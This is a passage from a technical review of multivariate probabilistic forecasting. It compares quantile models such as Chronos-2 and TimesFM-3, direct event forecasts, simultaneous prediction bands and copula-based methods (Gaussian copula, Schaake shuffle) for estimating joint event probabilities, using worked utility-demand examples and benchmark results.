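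Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to imitate a climate model, which produces maps of monthly average temperature, humidity and other variables. They asked how likely an extremely hot and dry July was in roughly the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For comparison, they drew about 10 million ordinary samples from the same network.

| Hot and dry July | Probability from 10 million ordinary samples | Probability if heat and dryness were independent | Saving in computation |
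|---|---|---|---|
| Least extreme | 1 in 320 | about 1 in 10,000 | 9 times |
| More extreme | 1 in 4,700 | about 1 in a million | 47 times |
| Most extreme | 1 in 72,000 | about 1 in 100 million | 1,413 times |

The steered estimates came within 4% of the reference in all three cases. For the most extreme event, the reference is uncertain by about 8%, because 10 million samples contain only about 139 such months. Multiplying the separate probabilities of heat and dryness makes the most extreme event look 1,384 times rarer than it is in the network. The factor was 31 for the least extreme event, so in this test the error from assuming independence grew as the events got rarer.

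The test involves two variables in a single month, not a path through time. The estimates also describe the network, which may differ from the climate. A forecaster who aims at an event has to choose it before drawing scenarios and run the method again for any other event, whereas a plain set of scenarios can be reused for events chosen later.

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Samples to Scenarios*, argue against sampling altogether because sampled futures come without probabilities, a limited number of them can miss rare outcomes, and drawing many takes a lot of computation. Their model, TimePrism, outputs a fixed list of scenarios in a single pass. It forecasts 25 possible trends and 25 possible seasonal patterns, adds each trend to each seasonal pattern to get 625 scenarios, and estimates a probability for each scenario. Training moves the scenario closest to the actual outcome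 even closer to it and raises that scenario's probability. A forecaster would find the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of the scenarios in which it happens.

Dai and colleagues compared TimePrism with seven other models on five datasets, including electricity use, solar power and road traffic. On CRPS, the common score for marginal forecasts, TimePrism was best on four datasets and second on the fifth. It was also best on all five for distortion, which measures how close the nearest scenario comes to the actual outcome. It needed about 2,000 times less computation than TACTiS-2, one of its strongest rivals, needed to produce 100 samples. These results are impressive for a model made of three simple linear layers, but the distortion comparison favours TimePrism because its 625 scenarios have more chances to include a close match than the 100 samples from each of the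 other models.

Neither score tests the probabilities of events that span several steps. Dai and colleagues' version of CRPS adds up the errors for each variable and step separately, so it doesn't measure whether the dependence between them is correct. The fixed list may also understate extremes, because training pulls each scenario towards the average of the outcomes nearest to it, and an average of extreme weeks is less extreme than the worst of them. A forecaster who samples scenarios can reduce the noise by drawing more, but lengthening TimePrism's list requires retraining the model.

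Each of M independent samples has a probability weight of 1/M, which is the weighting Dai and colleagues use when they score the other models. If 8 samples in 100 show a cloudy day with little solar power, the forecast probability of such a day is 8%. The complaint that samples have no probabilities therefore matters less when estimating the probability of an event. The complaints about rare events and computation are stronger, as the table of sample sizes shows.

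### Judging probabilities by eye

A computer can count scenarios exactly, but many people see a forecast only as a chart. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested whether people judge probabilities better from random draws than from error bars. They recruited 288 people online and split them into three groups of 96. One group saw error bars covering 95% of the values, another saw violin plots, which are wider where values are more common, and the third saw an animation that showed a new random draw every 0.4 seconds.

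The participants looked at measurements of chemicals in vials of sea water. In the questions about two chemicals, they estimated how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A.

| Question | Correct answer | Average error with animated draws | Average error with error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B above A, independent | 59% | 11 points | 38 points |
| B above A, independent | 76% | 13 points | 42 points |
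| B above A, independent | 96% | 9 points | 54 points |
| B above A, correlation 0.95 | 85% | 10 points | 60 points |
| B above both A and C, independent | 66% | 14 points | 36 points |

People shown violin plots did about as badly as those shown error bars. On the question whose correct answer was 76%, more than half of the people shown error bars guessed about 50 percentage points too low.

The correlated pair is the closest to the problem of separate error bars. Its chart did not show the correlation, so no reader could have worked out the answer from it. Someone who assumed independence and calculated correctly would have said 59%, 26 points too low. In the animation, A and B moved up and down together, and viewers only had to notice how often B was higher.

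People who saw error bars did better on some questions about a single chemical. When the values were widely spread, they misjudged the average by 2.1 units, compared with 9.6 for people who saw the animation. They were also slightly better at judging how often such a value fell within a given range.

The animation adds sampling error because viewers typically watched only 89 draws. Even with perfect counting, that gives a standard error of 4 or 5 points for most of these probabilities, so some of the viewers' average error of about 10 points came from the short viewing. Viewers in the study also made only simple comparisons between two or three numbers and did not have to judge a weekly total or a run of days from moving paths. A forecaster who already knows which event matters can avoid both problems by counting the scenarios and printing the probability next to the chart.

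## The case for staying with intervals

A forecaster must build a joint distribution before drawing and counting scenarios, and many users never need one. Some base their decisions on one variable at one step. Others know in advance which event matters and can forecast it directly. Still others only want a band that the whole path will probably stay inside.

### Decisions that need only one quantile

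Suppose the utility buys spare power separately for each region and day and cannot move it between them. Each missing unit costs 9, because the utility has to buy emergency power, and each unused unit costs 1. The utility should therefore keep adding power until the chance of needing more falls to 10%, where the expected saving from a little more power (9 × 10%) equals the expected waste (1 × 90%). The best purchase is the 90% quantile, 1.28 units above the forecast. The week's expected cost is the sum of the fourteen separate expected costs, however the forecast errors depend on each other, so using joint scenarios would lead to the same fourteen purchases.

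Many routine decisions work this way. Perez-Diaz and colleagues mention a manufacturer that sets furnace temperature alarms minute by minute and a telecom operator that adjusts its capacity in each interval.

Quantile models suit such decisions because their training penalizes errors in the same way. Quantile regression, the usual training method, penalizes a forecast of the 90% quantile by 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and by 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. The average penalty is smallest at the true 90% quantile. Training adds up these penalties over all variables, steps and quantile levels, so it doesn't reward a model for getting combinations of values right.

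The argument no longer holds if the utility can store fuel and share it between regions, because then only the weekly total matters. Fourteen separate purchases of 1.28 units add up to 17.9 units, but if the errors persist and are correlated between regions, as in the earlier example, 12.4 units would keep the chance of running short over the week at 10%. The utility cannot calculate this smaller total from the fourteen quantiles alone.

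### From sampled paths to quantiles

Amazon's Chronos models switched from sampling paths to predicting quantiles within two years. The model in *Chronos* (2024) sampled a value for the next step from its predicted distribution, added it to the history and did the same for each later step. Repeating the whole process produced many paths. Users could count events over time in these paths, but not events across regions, because the model forecast each series separately.

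Drawing paths this way is slow because a 64-step path takes 64 predictions in a row. The next version, Chronos-Bolt, predicted quantiles for many steps at once. According to Amazon's description of *Chronos-Bolt (Mini)*, this made the models up to 250 times faster and 20 times more memory-efficient than the original models of the same size. Some of that gain comes from predicting many steps together, which a model of whole paths could also do.

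*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) kept the quantiles and let the model use information from related series. The model produces 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each variable and step, and forecasts about 300 series per second on one mid-range graphics processor. An extended version of the paper (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compared it with models that forecasters train separately for each task. On the quantile score of fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2's improvement over a simple seasonal rule was 15.1 percentage points larger than that of the best task-specific model. Chronos-2 was also about 1,000 times faster once training and tuning time are included.

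The same paper tested the model on weekly rates of respiratory illness in 31 European countries, without training it on any of them. One week ahead, it was competitive with the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's combined forecast from many modelling teams. Further ahead, it was significantly better. Sherratt and colleagues had accepted weekly quantiles for this kind of short-term monitoring, and in this test a general quantile model performed at least as well as a group of specialists.

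Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every variable and step in a single pass. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it ranked first among pretrained models on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both its point forecasts and its quantiles. Other groups found similar results. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) placed TimesFM-3 ahead of Chronos-2 and the other leading models on a fev-bench leaderboard of 29 methods. In October, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided its tests into eight categories and found that TimesFM-3 ranked first in at least five of them in every set of tests.

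### What the benchmarks measure

These benchmarks score each variable at each step separately. fev-bench uses one score for point forecast error and another for quantile loss, both scaled so that large and small series count alike. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built TIME from 50 datasets and 98 tasks. It uses a point score and CRPS, which amounts to averaging the quantile loss over all levels. Nine of the twelve models they tested output quantiles. For the other three, which output distributions, they drew 100 samples and reduced them to quantiles before scoring, so any dependence in the samples had no effect on the ranking.

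A multivariate model can still forecast each variable separately. On 68 of the fev-bench tasks, a model can use related series or outside information such as promotions and weather forecasts. Chronos-2 improved by 4.1 points on the point score when it did so. But it uses the other series to sharpen each variable's marginal forecast, and still outputs a separate list of quantiles for each one. It may learn that demand in the north predicts demand in the south, and produce better ranges for both, without giving the probability that both regions run short on the same day.

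A forecast can also score well while looking unlike any real future. Qiao and colleagues show a series with sharp spikes for which an older TimesFM model scored well while missing the spikes. They found that models often forecast nearly flat lines when a series varies a lot. A flat line can be correct for each step taken separately. In the ten toy outbreaks, which each peaked on a different day, the correct median was zero on every day, but that forecast doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a spike will occur.

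The size of a model's lead is less certain than its rank, because a model may have trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the training data of all 22 models studied. Even a 0.1% overlap could shift the percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Qiao and colleagues chose datasets for TIME that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, so a high rank there is better evidence of skill. This advantage will fade as developers train new models on data that includes TIME's sources.

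Quantile models are therefore a strong choice when a decision depends on one variable at one step and the required quantile is within the model's range. TimesFM-3 predicts nine quantiles, the highest of which is 90%. A user who needs the 99% quantile must extrapolate, which Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider unreliable, or use a model that predicts it, such as Chronos-2. Among the models that support extreme quantiles, Chronos-2 had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons.

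### Forecasting the event itself

A forecaster who knows the event in advance can turn it into a single variable. The utility can add up the demands in each past week and forecast the total as its own series, without forecasting fourteen demands and working out how their errors combine. The marginal distribution of the total is then enough to give the probability of the event.

Estimating the spread of the total error from past totals needs no dependence model because those totals already contain the effect of the dependence. When errors persist and are correlated between regions, the total error has a standard deviation of 9.7, which depends on 91 correlations, but the utility doesn't have to estimate any of them. With 104 past weeks of total errors, it can estimate the standard deviation directly, with a typical error of about 7%. If the errors are normal, its estimate of the probability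 that the total passes 14 will usually lie between 6.1% and 8.9%, and the true value is 7.5%.

A direct forecast also avoids errors that cancel in the total, such as those from a factory that moves production between the regions.

A forecaster can train a classifier to estimate the probability of an event. Each past week gets the label 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the classifier learns to predict the label from what was known before the week began. If training minimises the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, the best possible prediction is the true probability of the event given that information. The event can involve any number of variables and days, because each week still has only one label.

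In *When, Not How Much*, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested direct event forecasts on sparse series, which are mostly zeros, such as the daily sales of a single product. The task was to rank 64 future days or hours by how likely each was to contain any activity. For the direct forecasts, they trained a simple linear classifier on each of six pretrained models' internal representations of the series, without changing the models themselves. They compared these classifiers with the same six models' ordinary point forecasts, and also compared the point forecasts of twelve models with a simple seasonal pattern. A score of 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

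| Series | Largest gain over the seasonal pattern, point forecasts | Largest gain over the seasonal pattern, event classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases on Amazon | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Grocery sales by store and item | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Sales in the M5 forecasting competition | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| New York taxi pickups | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Views of Wikipedia pages | 0.006 | 0.057 |

The classifiers beat the same model's point forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. One reason is that many models give the median as their point forecast. If the chance of a sale on a given day is below 50%, the median number of sales is zero, so the forecast is the same whether that chance is 1% or 49%.

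This is good evidence for forecasting an event directly instead of reading it off a point forecast, but it provides little evidence about how direct forecasts compare with scenarios. Schoess and von Wangenheim didn't compare the classifiers with simulated paths, and each of their events concerned one variable at one step, so a full marginal distribution would have been enough. When they averaged the predicted quantiles instead of taking the median, most of the models that forecast the median improved, and on two datasets the best of these rankings rivalled the classifiers. So at least part of the classifiers' advantage came from how the other models reduced a distribution to a single number.

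Fair's recession test came closer to such a comparison, because the simulated economy beat the simplest direct forecast, which always gives the historical frequency of recessions. But that forecast is a weak benchmark, and Fair had already fitted the model to most of the data.

### New questions, contradictions and rare combinations

A direct forecast covers only the quantity that the forecaster chose. A forecast of the whole distribution of the weekly total gives the probability of exceeding any limit on that total, but not on a total over four days or over one region. The fourteen quantities have 16,369 different totals of two or more, and there are also questions about peaks, runs and first crossings. A forecaster who still has the history can train a new model for each question, but an operator deciding within the hour may not have time. Past totals can also go out of date. For example,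 if the utility takes over a third region, they no longer describe the demand it has to meet, but a forecaster with scenarios for all three regions can add them up to get the new total.

Separate forecasts can also contradict each other. One classifier might give a 20% chance that the north passes its limit during the week, and another a 22% chance that it passes its limit by Wednesday, even though the second probability can't be higher than the first. The forecaster can correct an obvious conflict like this one, but every new event adds relationships to check. Probabilities counted from a single set of scenarios can't conflict in this way.

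Ansari and colleagues measured a related problem in Australian tourism data, where national figures are the sum of regional ones. They forecast each series with Chronos-2 and compared the direct forecast of a total with the sum of the forecasts of its parts.

| Data | Average gap, each series forecast alone | Average gap, all series forecast together |
|---|---|---|
| 89 quarterly series | 3.8% | 2.0% |
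| 555 monthly series | 15.2% | 4.4% |

Sharing information between the series made the forecasts more consistent but did not eliminate the disagreement. Some disagreement is legitimate if the forecasts are medians, which need not add up, but a planner with two different numbers for national tourism still has to choose one.

Rare combinations are the hardest case for a direct forecast. An event with a 1% chance each week happens about five times in ten years. Estimating its probability by counting past cases gives a relative error of 44%, and a classifier has only those five cases from which to learn which conditions lead to the event. If the chance is 0.1% a week, there is a 59% probability that the ten years contain no cases, in which case a classifier can only learn that the event never happens.

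A joint model can learn from every day in those ten years, because it estimates how errors usually occur together and uses that to calculate the probability of a combination that hasn't happened yet. This is an extrapolation, and errors may be related differently in extreme weeks than in ordinary ones. But an uncertain estimate is more useful to the utility than a forecast of zero.

### Widening the intervals until the path fits

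Users who want to know where the whole path will probably go can use a simultaneous band. The simplest way to build one is the Bonferroni method. If each of n ranges misses with probability α/n, then by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one miss is at most α. For a 90% band around the utility's fourteen demands, each range may miss with probability 0.1/14, or about 0.7%. Its half-width is then 2.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a separate 90% interval.

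The method needs only marginals, but it needs quantiles far into their tails. The ends of these ranges are the 0.36% and 99.64% quantiles, which lie outside the quantile range of Chronos-2 and far outside that of TimesFM-3. Without going beyond its 1% and 99% quantiles, Chronos-2 can support a 90% Bonferroni band for at most five quantities.

The Bonferroni band is also often too wide. For jointly normal errors, the correct half-width is 2.67 standard deviations if the errors are independent and 1.64 if they are all equal. Every other correlation pattern gives a width between these two, so finding the right one requires information about how the errors depend on each other.

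An older method, which the statistician Henry Scheffé developed in the 1950s, adds up the squared errors after adjusting for their variances and correlations, and finds the limit that this sum stays under with 95% probability. The futures within the limit form an ellipse or, with more dimensions, an ellipsoid. To show a range for each step on a chart, the forecaster uses the Scheffé projection, the smallest box that contains the ellipsoid.

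Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, show that this step makes the box too wide, using two independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. Their example concerns estimates of two means, but the same numbers apply to two forecast errors. The 95% region is a circle with radius √5.99 = 2.45, so the box has a half-width of 2.45. The box's corners lie outside the circle, so the box contains both errors more than 95% of the time. A half-width of 2.24 gives exactly 95%, because the larger of the two absolute errors stays below 2.24 that often.

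The projection gets worse as the horizon grows. For the fourteen demands, a 90% box has a half-width of 4.59, far wider than the Bonferroni band. The box is this wide because the ellipsoid covers every weighted sum of the errors at once, including the weekly total, coverage that most users of a band don't need.

In *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts*, Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino (2012) considered the projection too cautious because it allows for all the uncertainty falling on a single step. They proposed a smaller box that spreads the uncertainty evenly over the steps, with its corners on the ellipse.

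| Method for two independent errors, aiming at 95% | Half-width | Probability that both errors stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.96 | 90.3% |
| Larger of the two errors | 2.24 | 95.0% |
| Bonferroni | 2.24 | 95.1% |
| Scheffé projection | 2.45 | 97.2% |
| Box of Jordà and colleagues | 1.73 | 84.0% |

The smaller box is narrower than the separate intervals, so it can't contain the whole path 95% of the time. Jordà and colleagues accept this because they want to detect paths that are unusual as a whole, not every path with one stray value. In their simulations, the bands were too narrow to cover whole paths but close to target on their own measure of how unusual a path is, and path coverage improved as errors became more persistent. Wolf and Wunderli judge the same kind of band by whether it contains the whole path, and reject it because its coverage fell as low as 27% in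 some simulations with a 90% target. A forecaster who tells users that the path has a 90% chance of staying inside the band needs this stricter test.

Jordà and colleagues can also build bands from past forecast errors alone, without access to the forecasting model. They did this for the growth and inflation forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's staff, who don't publish their model. But the method needs a long record. With 40 past forecasts, coverage of whole paths was on average up to 9 percentage points lower than with known parameters, and with 80 it was up to 6 points lower.

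### The largest error on the path

Wolf and Wunderli's method extends the 2.24 example to any number of steps and any dependence between them. They fit a model to the history and use it to generate an artificial history and an artificial future. They then refit the model to the artificial history, forecast the artificial future, and divide each step's error by its estimated standard error. They keep only the largest standardised error, ignoring sign, and repeat the process at least 1,000 times to find the value that 90% of these largest errors fall below. At each step, the band is the forecast plus or minus this value times the standard error.

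The method accounts for dependence because the errors within each simulated future depend on each other as they do in the fitted model. If the errors move together, the largest error is usually smaller, so the band is narrower.

For long horizons, Wolf and Wunderli relax the rule to allow a few misses. With 24 monthly forecasts, a user may accept up to two months outside the band. The method then uses the third-largest error from each artificial future instead of the largest, which gives a narrower band.

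The methods were tested on US economic growth, using 120 quarters of data to forecast the next 12 for each of 126 starting dates. They were also tested in simulations where the process generating the data was known, including one with 24 steps and 100 past observations. All the methods had a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Paths inside, US growth | Paths inside, simulation | Average width, simulation |
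|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% intervals | 64.3% | 27.2% | 6.7 |
| Scheffé band of Jordà and Marcellino | 73.0% | 84.2% | 13.4 |
| Largest error | 89.7% | 89.3% | 11.4 |
| Largest error, one miss allowed | 85.7% | 89.5% | 10.1 |
| Largest error, two misses allowed | 87.3% | 89.3% | 9.0 |

In the last two rows, a path counts as inside if it has no more than the allowed number of misses. The largest-error band came close to its target in both tests, and in the simulation it was narrower than the Scheffé band while covering more paths. There are too few growth data to distinguish 89.7% from 85.7%, because the 126 periods overlap and contain far fewer than 126 independent outcomes. The simulations used 100,000 paths each and are better evidence that the method works.

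A band can also cover several variables. Kolsrud (2015), in *A Time-Simultaneous Prediction Box for a Multivariate Time Series*, takes a large set of simulated futures, ranks them by distance from the centre, and draws a box around the most central ones. One example used 1,000 simulated futures for the number of women and men in Norway from 2000 to 2050. The resulting box should contain both populations throughout the period with 90% probability.

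Conformal prediction can give a band a guarantee that doesn't rely on the forecasting model being right. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a version for whole paths. The forecaster takes past weeks that the model did not train on and finds the largest standardised error in each. With 99 such weeks, the 90th smallest of these values sets the width of a 90% band. If the coming week is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the weeks is equally probable, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which keeps the whole path inside the band.

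The guarantee doesn't require normal errors or a dependence model. This is a strong advantage, because scenarios from a wrong model have no guarantee. But the guarantee does require exchangeability, which time series often violate because one hot week makes another more likely and demand patterns change over the years. The 90% coverage is also an average over weeks, so the band may cover far fewer paths during heatwaves and more in mild weather.

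### Event probabilities from a band

A simultaneous band bounds the probability of some events. If a 90% band stays below a capacity limit at every step, a path that crosses the limit must leave the band, so the probability of a crossing is at most 10%. This holds for any limit above the band, including one the user chooses later. A direct forecast of a single event doesn't have that advantage.

The actual probability is still unknown. Suppose each region can absorb demand up to 3 units above its forecast on each day. The utility's 90% Bonferroni band ends 2.69 units above the forecast, so the chance of any breach is at most 10%. The true probability is 1.9% if the errors are independent and 0.1% if they are all equal. The utility can lower the bound to 1.9% by widening the band until its top reaches 3 units above the forecast and counting only misses above it. This is the Boole bound from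 the marginals, and it is still fourteen times too high if all the errors are equal. If each region could absorb only 2.5 units, the 90% band would extend past that capacity and no longer show that the chance of a breach is at most 10%.

For the weekly total, the band is much less useful. If all fourteen errors stay within ±2.69, their total stays within ±37.7, so the band implies only that the total error is within ±37.7 with at least 90% probability. The true 90% range is ±6.2 if the errors are independent, ±16.0 if they persist and are correlated between regions, and ±23.0 if they are all equal. The band therefore doesn't help the utility judge its chance of running short of fuel.

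Under the relaxed rule, a path can exceed the limit by any amount on the two days it is allowed to leave the band, so a band that stays below the limit no longer bounds the chance of any crossing. It still bounds the chance of crossing on three or more days, which would help a user who worries about long spells of high demand.

Computing the narrower bands also takes much of the work that intervals were supposed to avoid. Wolf and Wunderli simulate at least 1,000 future paths to find the width of their band, and Kolsrud starts from a set of simulated futures. A forecaster with such simulations can get the probability that the total passes 14 directly, by counting how often it does.

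## The case for adding dependence to separate forecasts

Many forecasters add dependence to a quantile model themselves. They keep the best marginals available, estimate from past data how the quantities vary together, and join the two with a copula. By Sklar's theorem, the result is a valid joint distribution with the original marginals, so the forecast for each variable and step does not change.

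The two parts are also easy to maintain separately. A utility can switch to a better quantile model and keep its dependence estimates, or improve those estimates without retraining the model.

### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The usual choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from correlated normal variables. The forecaster converts each past value to its percentile within its own series, then to the standard normal value at that percentile. A day at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28 and a median day becomes 0. The correlations between these normal scores describe the dependence, whatever the shape of the original data.

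Next, the computer draws normal values with those correlations. Suppose the scores of the northern and southern regions have a correlation of 0.5. The computer draws two independent normal values, say 1.10 and −0.40. It keeps 1.10 for the north and mixes the two for the south:

0.5 × 1.10 + √(1 − 0.5²) × (−0.40) = 0.20.

It then converts each value back to a percentile. A standard normal variable falls below 1.10 with probability 86.4% and below 0.20 with probability 58.1%, so this scenario puts the north at its 86.4% quantile and the south at its 58.1% quantile.

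Finally, it reads those quantiles off the forecast. If the model's 80% and 90% quantiles for the north are 104 and 110, interpolation puts the 86.4% quantile at about 107.8. If the southern 50% and 60% quantiles are 80 and 83, the southern value is 82.4. Repeating the draw gives as many scenarios as the utility wants. Each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the scenarios reproduce the forecast's marginals, even if those are skewed.

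The last step needs the whole marginal distribution, but TimesFM-3 forecasts only the quantiles from 10% to 90%. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) fills in the upper tail by adding the gap between the 80% and 90% quantiles each time the remaining probability halves. For the north, that gives 116 at 95%, 122 at 97.5% and about 130 at 99%. If the errors are independent, most weekly peaks lie above the 90% quantile, so they would come from this filled-in tail, and a copula cannot correct errors in it.

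The number of correlations also grows quickly with the number of values being forecast. The utility's fourteen quantities have 91 correlations. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian copula to build scenarios of demand, wind and solar power for a large US grid operator. Its largest problem, a two-day forecast for solar farms, had 10,848 values and so about 59 million correlations.

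A common shortcut is to estimate one set of correlations between variables and another between time steps, and multiply them. The electricity example did this with 0.5 between regions and 0.8 between neighbouring days, so two numbers replaced 91 correlations. The shortcut forces the correlation between the north on Monday and the south on Tuesday to equal the one between the south on Monday and the north on Tuesday. If hot weather usually reaches the north a day earlier, the shortcut cannot represent that lag.

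### Borrowing the order of past days

Weather forecasters often copy the dependence from real data by reordering the forecast values, rather than using a formula. Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced this method in *The Schaake shuffle* (2004) for local rain and temperature forecasts that did not vary together realistically across neighbouring stations or persist realistically from one day to the next.

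Suppose the utility wants five scenarios for three quantities: northern demand on Monday, northern demand on Tuesday, and southern demand on Monday. It takes five evenly spaced quantiles from each marginal forecast. For the north, these are 61, 64, 66, 69 and 74 on Monday and 60, 64, 67, 71 and 77 on Tuesday. For the south, they are 36, 38, 40, 43 and 47. It then picks five past weeks and, for each quantity, ranks the demand in those weeks from lowest to highest.

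| Past week | Demand in that week | Ranks | New scenario | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 55, 31 | 3, 4, 3 | 66, 71, 40 | 177 |
| B | 47, 46, 30 | 1, 1, 2 | 61, 60, 38 | 159 |
| C | 60, 58, 38 | 5, 5, 5 | 74, 77, 47 | 198 |
| D | 50, 51, 27 | 2, 2, 1 | 64, 64, 36 | 164 |
| E | 55, 53, 33 | 4, 3, 4 | 69, 67, 43 | 179 |

In week A, northern demand ranked third on Monday and fourth on Tuesday, so the first new scenario gets the third-lowest Monday value and the fourth-lowest Tuesday value. Each column still holds the same five forecast values, in a different order. The total passes 190 in one of the five scenarios. If the utility combined the values independently, the total would pass 190 in 5 of the 125 possible combinations, or 4%.

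*Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013) takes the ranks from the current forecast instead of from history. A weather service runs its model many times with slightly different inputs to get a raw ensemble. The runs usually have errors in their averages and spreads, so forecasters correct the marginals statistically. They then sample from each corrected marginal and arrange the values in the same rank order as the raw runs. If most runs that are warm in one city are also warm in the next, the corrected scenarios keep that pattern.

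Each source of ranks has a weakness. The standard Schaake shuffle ignores the current weather, so Roman Schefzik's *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) uses only past dates on which the forecasts resembled today's. This requires a long archive of forecasts as well as observations. Ensemble copula coupling needs a model whose runs are interchangeable and have realistic dependence. *COBASE* (Flos, François and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 17 runs of a regional Austrian system were not interchangeable because they used different physical assumptions.

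The number of scenarios is limited too. Seventeen runs give probabilities in steps of about 6%. Four years of records contain about 116 days within two weeks of a given calendar date, far too few for a precise estimate of a 1% event. A Gaussian copula can produce any number of scenarios, but a small set of random draws represents each marginal less accurately than the same number of evenly spaced quantiles. Flos and colleagues draw from a copula and use only the ranks of the draws to reorder evenly spaced quantiles. In tests on temperature and humidity in Austria and the Netherlands, their method beat ordinary copula sampling throughout and roughly matched the best reordering methods.

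Lakatos (2026) notes in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* that comparisons of the reordering methods have not produced a general winner, and instead searches for a good order directly. The search starts from the ranks of 50 past observations, swaps two ranks at a random station, and keeps the swap if the forecasts for past days would have scored better. On German wind and temperature forecasts for April to December 2016, this improved on the strongest rivals by 1.1% to 2.0% on the energy score, which extends CRPS to whole scenarios, and by 5.5% to 8.0% on the variogram score, which grades the differences between pairs of values. The search had optimised these two scores on earlier data, so it should do better on them than on other measures.

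### A whole path from one number

For a single series, one number can be enough to describe the dependence between future steps. Models such as TimesFM predict the marginals for all future steps in one run, but sampling paths one step at a time, as the original Chronos did, takes 1,400 runs for a hundred 14-day paths.

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, avoid this with a Gaussian copula in which the correlation between steps i and j is ρ to the power |i − j|, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series' history. The model runs once, and the copula turns the model's marginal forecasts into any number of paths with almost no further computation.

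They compared the two approaches on economic, business and tourism series from four collections, using three pretrained models and ten paths per series. On daily data from the M4 forecasting competition, the copula was faster than step-by-step sampling by a factor of 3.7 with Chronos-Bolt, 72 with TiRex and 100 with TimesFM. Its paths generally matched or beat the step-by-step paths on the variogram score and often had better marginals, especially at longer horizons. When a model samples one step at a time, an early error enters the history and distorts every later step, and some of the step-by-step paths in the paper suddenly grow exponentially. The copula's paths use the original marginals for every step, so such errors can't build up.

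Baron and colleagues also trained small neural networks to choose ρ for each series. The best network improved the variogram score on three of four test datasets. Although the networks had trained only with Chronos-Bolt's marginals, they often helped other models by a similar amount, so forecasters might be able to train one dependence model and use it with many quantile models.

The simple rule has a weakness that these scores don't isolate. Its copula should describe how the forecast errors are correlated, but ρ measures the correlation between the values themselves. In a random walk, for example, each daily change is independent of the previous ones, but neighbouring values have a correlation close to 1. The copula therefore makes the errors on all fourteen days almost perfectly correlated. The true error on day 14 is the sum of fourteen independent changes, and the error on day 1 is the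 first of them, so the correlation between the two is only √(1/14), or about 0.27.

The correlation between regions' past demand can also be mistaken for the correlation between their forecast errors. Suppose northern and southern demand share a weekly pattern with variance 4, which the model forecasts perfectly, and each region adds an independent error with variance 1. Past demand in the two regions then has a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8, but the forecast errors are uncorrelated. If a utility used 0.8 as the correlation between same-day errors and treated different days as independent, it would put the probability of the total passing 14 at 0.26% instead of 0.009%. Ranking each past outcome within the forecast made for it avoids this mistake, but requires an archive of past forecasts.

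### What added dependence changes when the marginals stay fixed

A fair test of this approach must change only the dependence. Choi and colleagues ran one on 14 multivariate tasks from fev-bench, using Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 without retraining. For each variable and step, they gave every method the same set of values from the model's marginal forecast, so the methods differed only in how they combined those values into paths.

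One version of the Gaussian copula linked the time steps within each series, one linked different series at the same time step, and one did both. Another method copied the ranks of past blocks of data, as in the Schaake shuffle. The table shows the average improvement over independent sampling with 100 paths.

| Added dependence | Variogram score over time | Variogram score between series | Energy score | CRPS for the largest value |
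|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 21.6% | 0.0% | 2.65% | 24.6% |
| Between series | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.52% | 26.1% |
| Ranks of past blocks | 20.1% | 3.9% | 1.79% | 21.3% |

The last column is the closest to an event query. It shows the score for forecasting the highest value across all series and future time steps, with all series on a common scale. Adding dependence over time improved this score by about a quarter. Adding dependence between series improved the score designed to detect that dependence but hardly changed the energy score.

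Linking time steps helped on all 14 tasks. Linking series helped on 11, with results ranging from a 16.4% gain on daily air quality to a 9.1% loss on weekly new COVID-19 cases in the UK. On forecasts of the overall average, which is a rescaled total, linking both time and series improved CRPS by only 6.6%, compared with 10.3% for time alone. The 6.6% includes a 98% deterioration on the air quality task, which had only three forecasts per model. Without that task, the average gain would be 14.6%.

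Much of the benefit came from simply assuming that errors persist. When Choi and colleagues fixed the correlation between neighbouring steps at 0.9 for every series, the variogram score over time improved by 20.3%. Estimating the correlation from each task's history improved it by 21.5%, a difference within the noise. The improvement was 7.3% with the correlation fixed at 0.5 and 14.6% at 0.99. In the electricity example, where the true correlation is 0.8, assuming 0.9 would give a 9.8% probability of passing 14 instead of the true 7.5%, which is still far closer than the probability from assuming independence.

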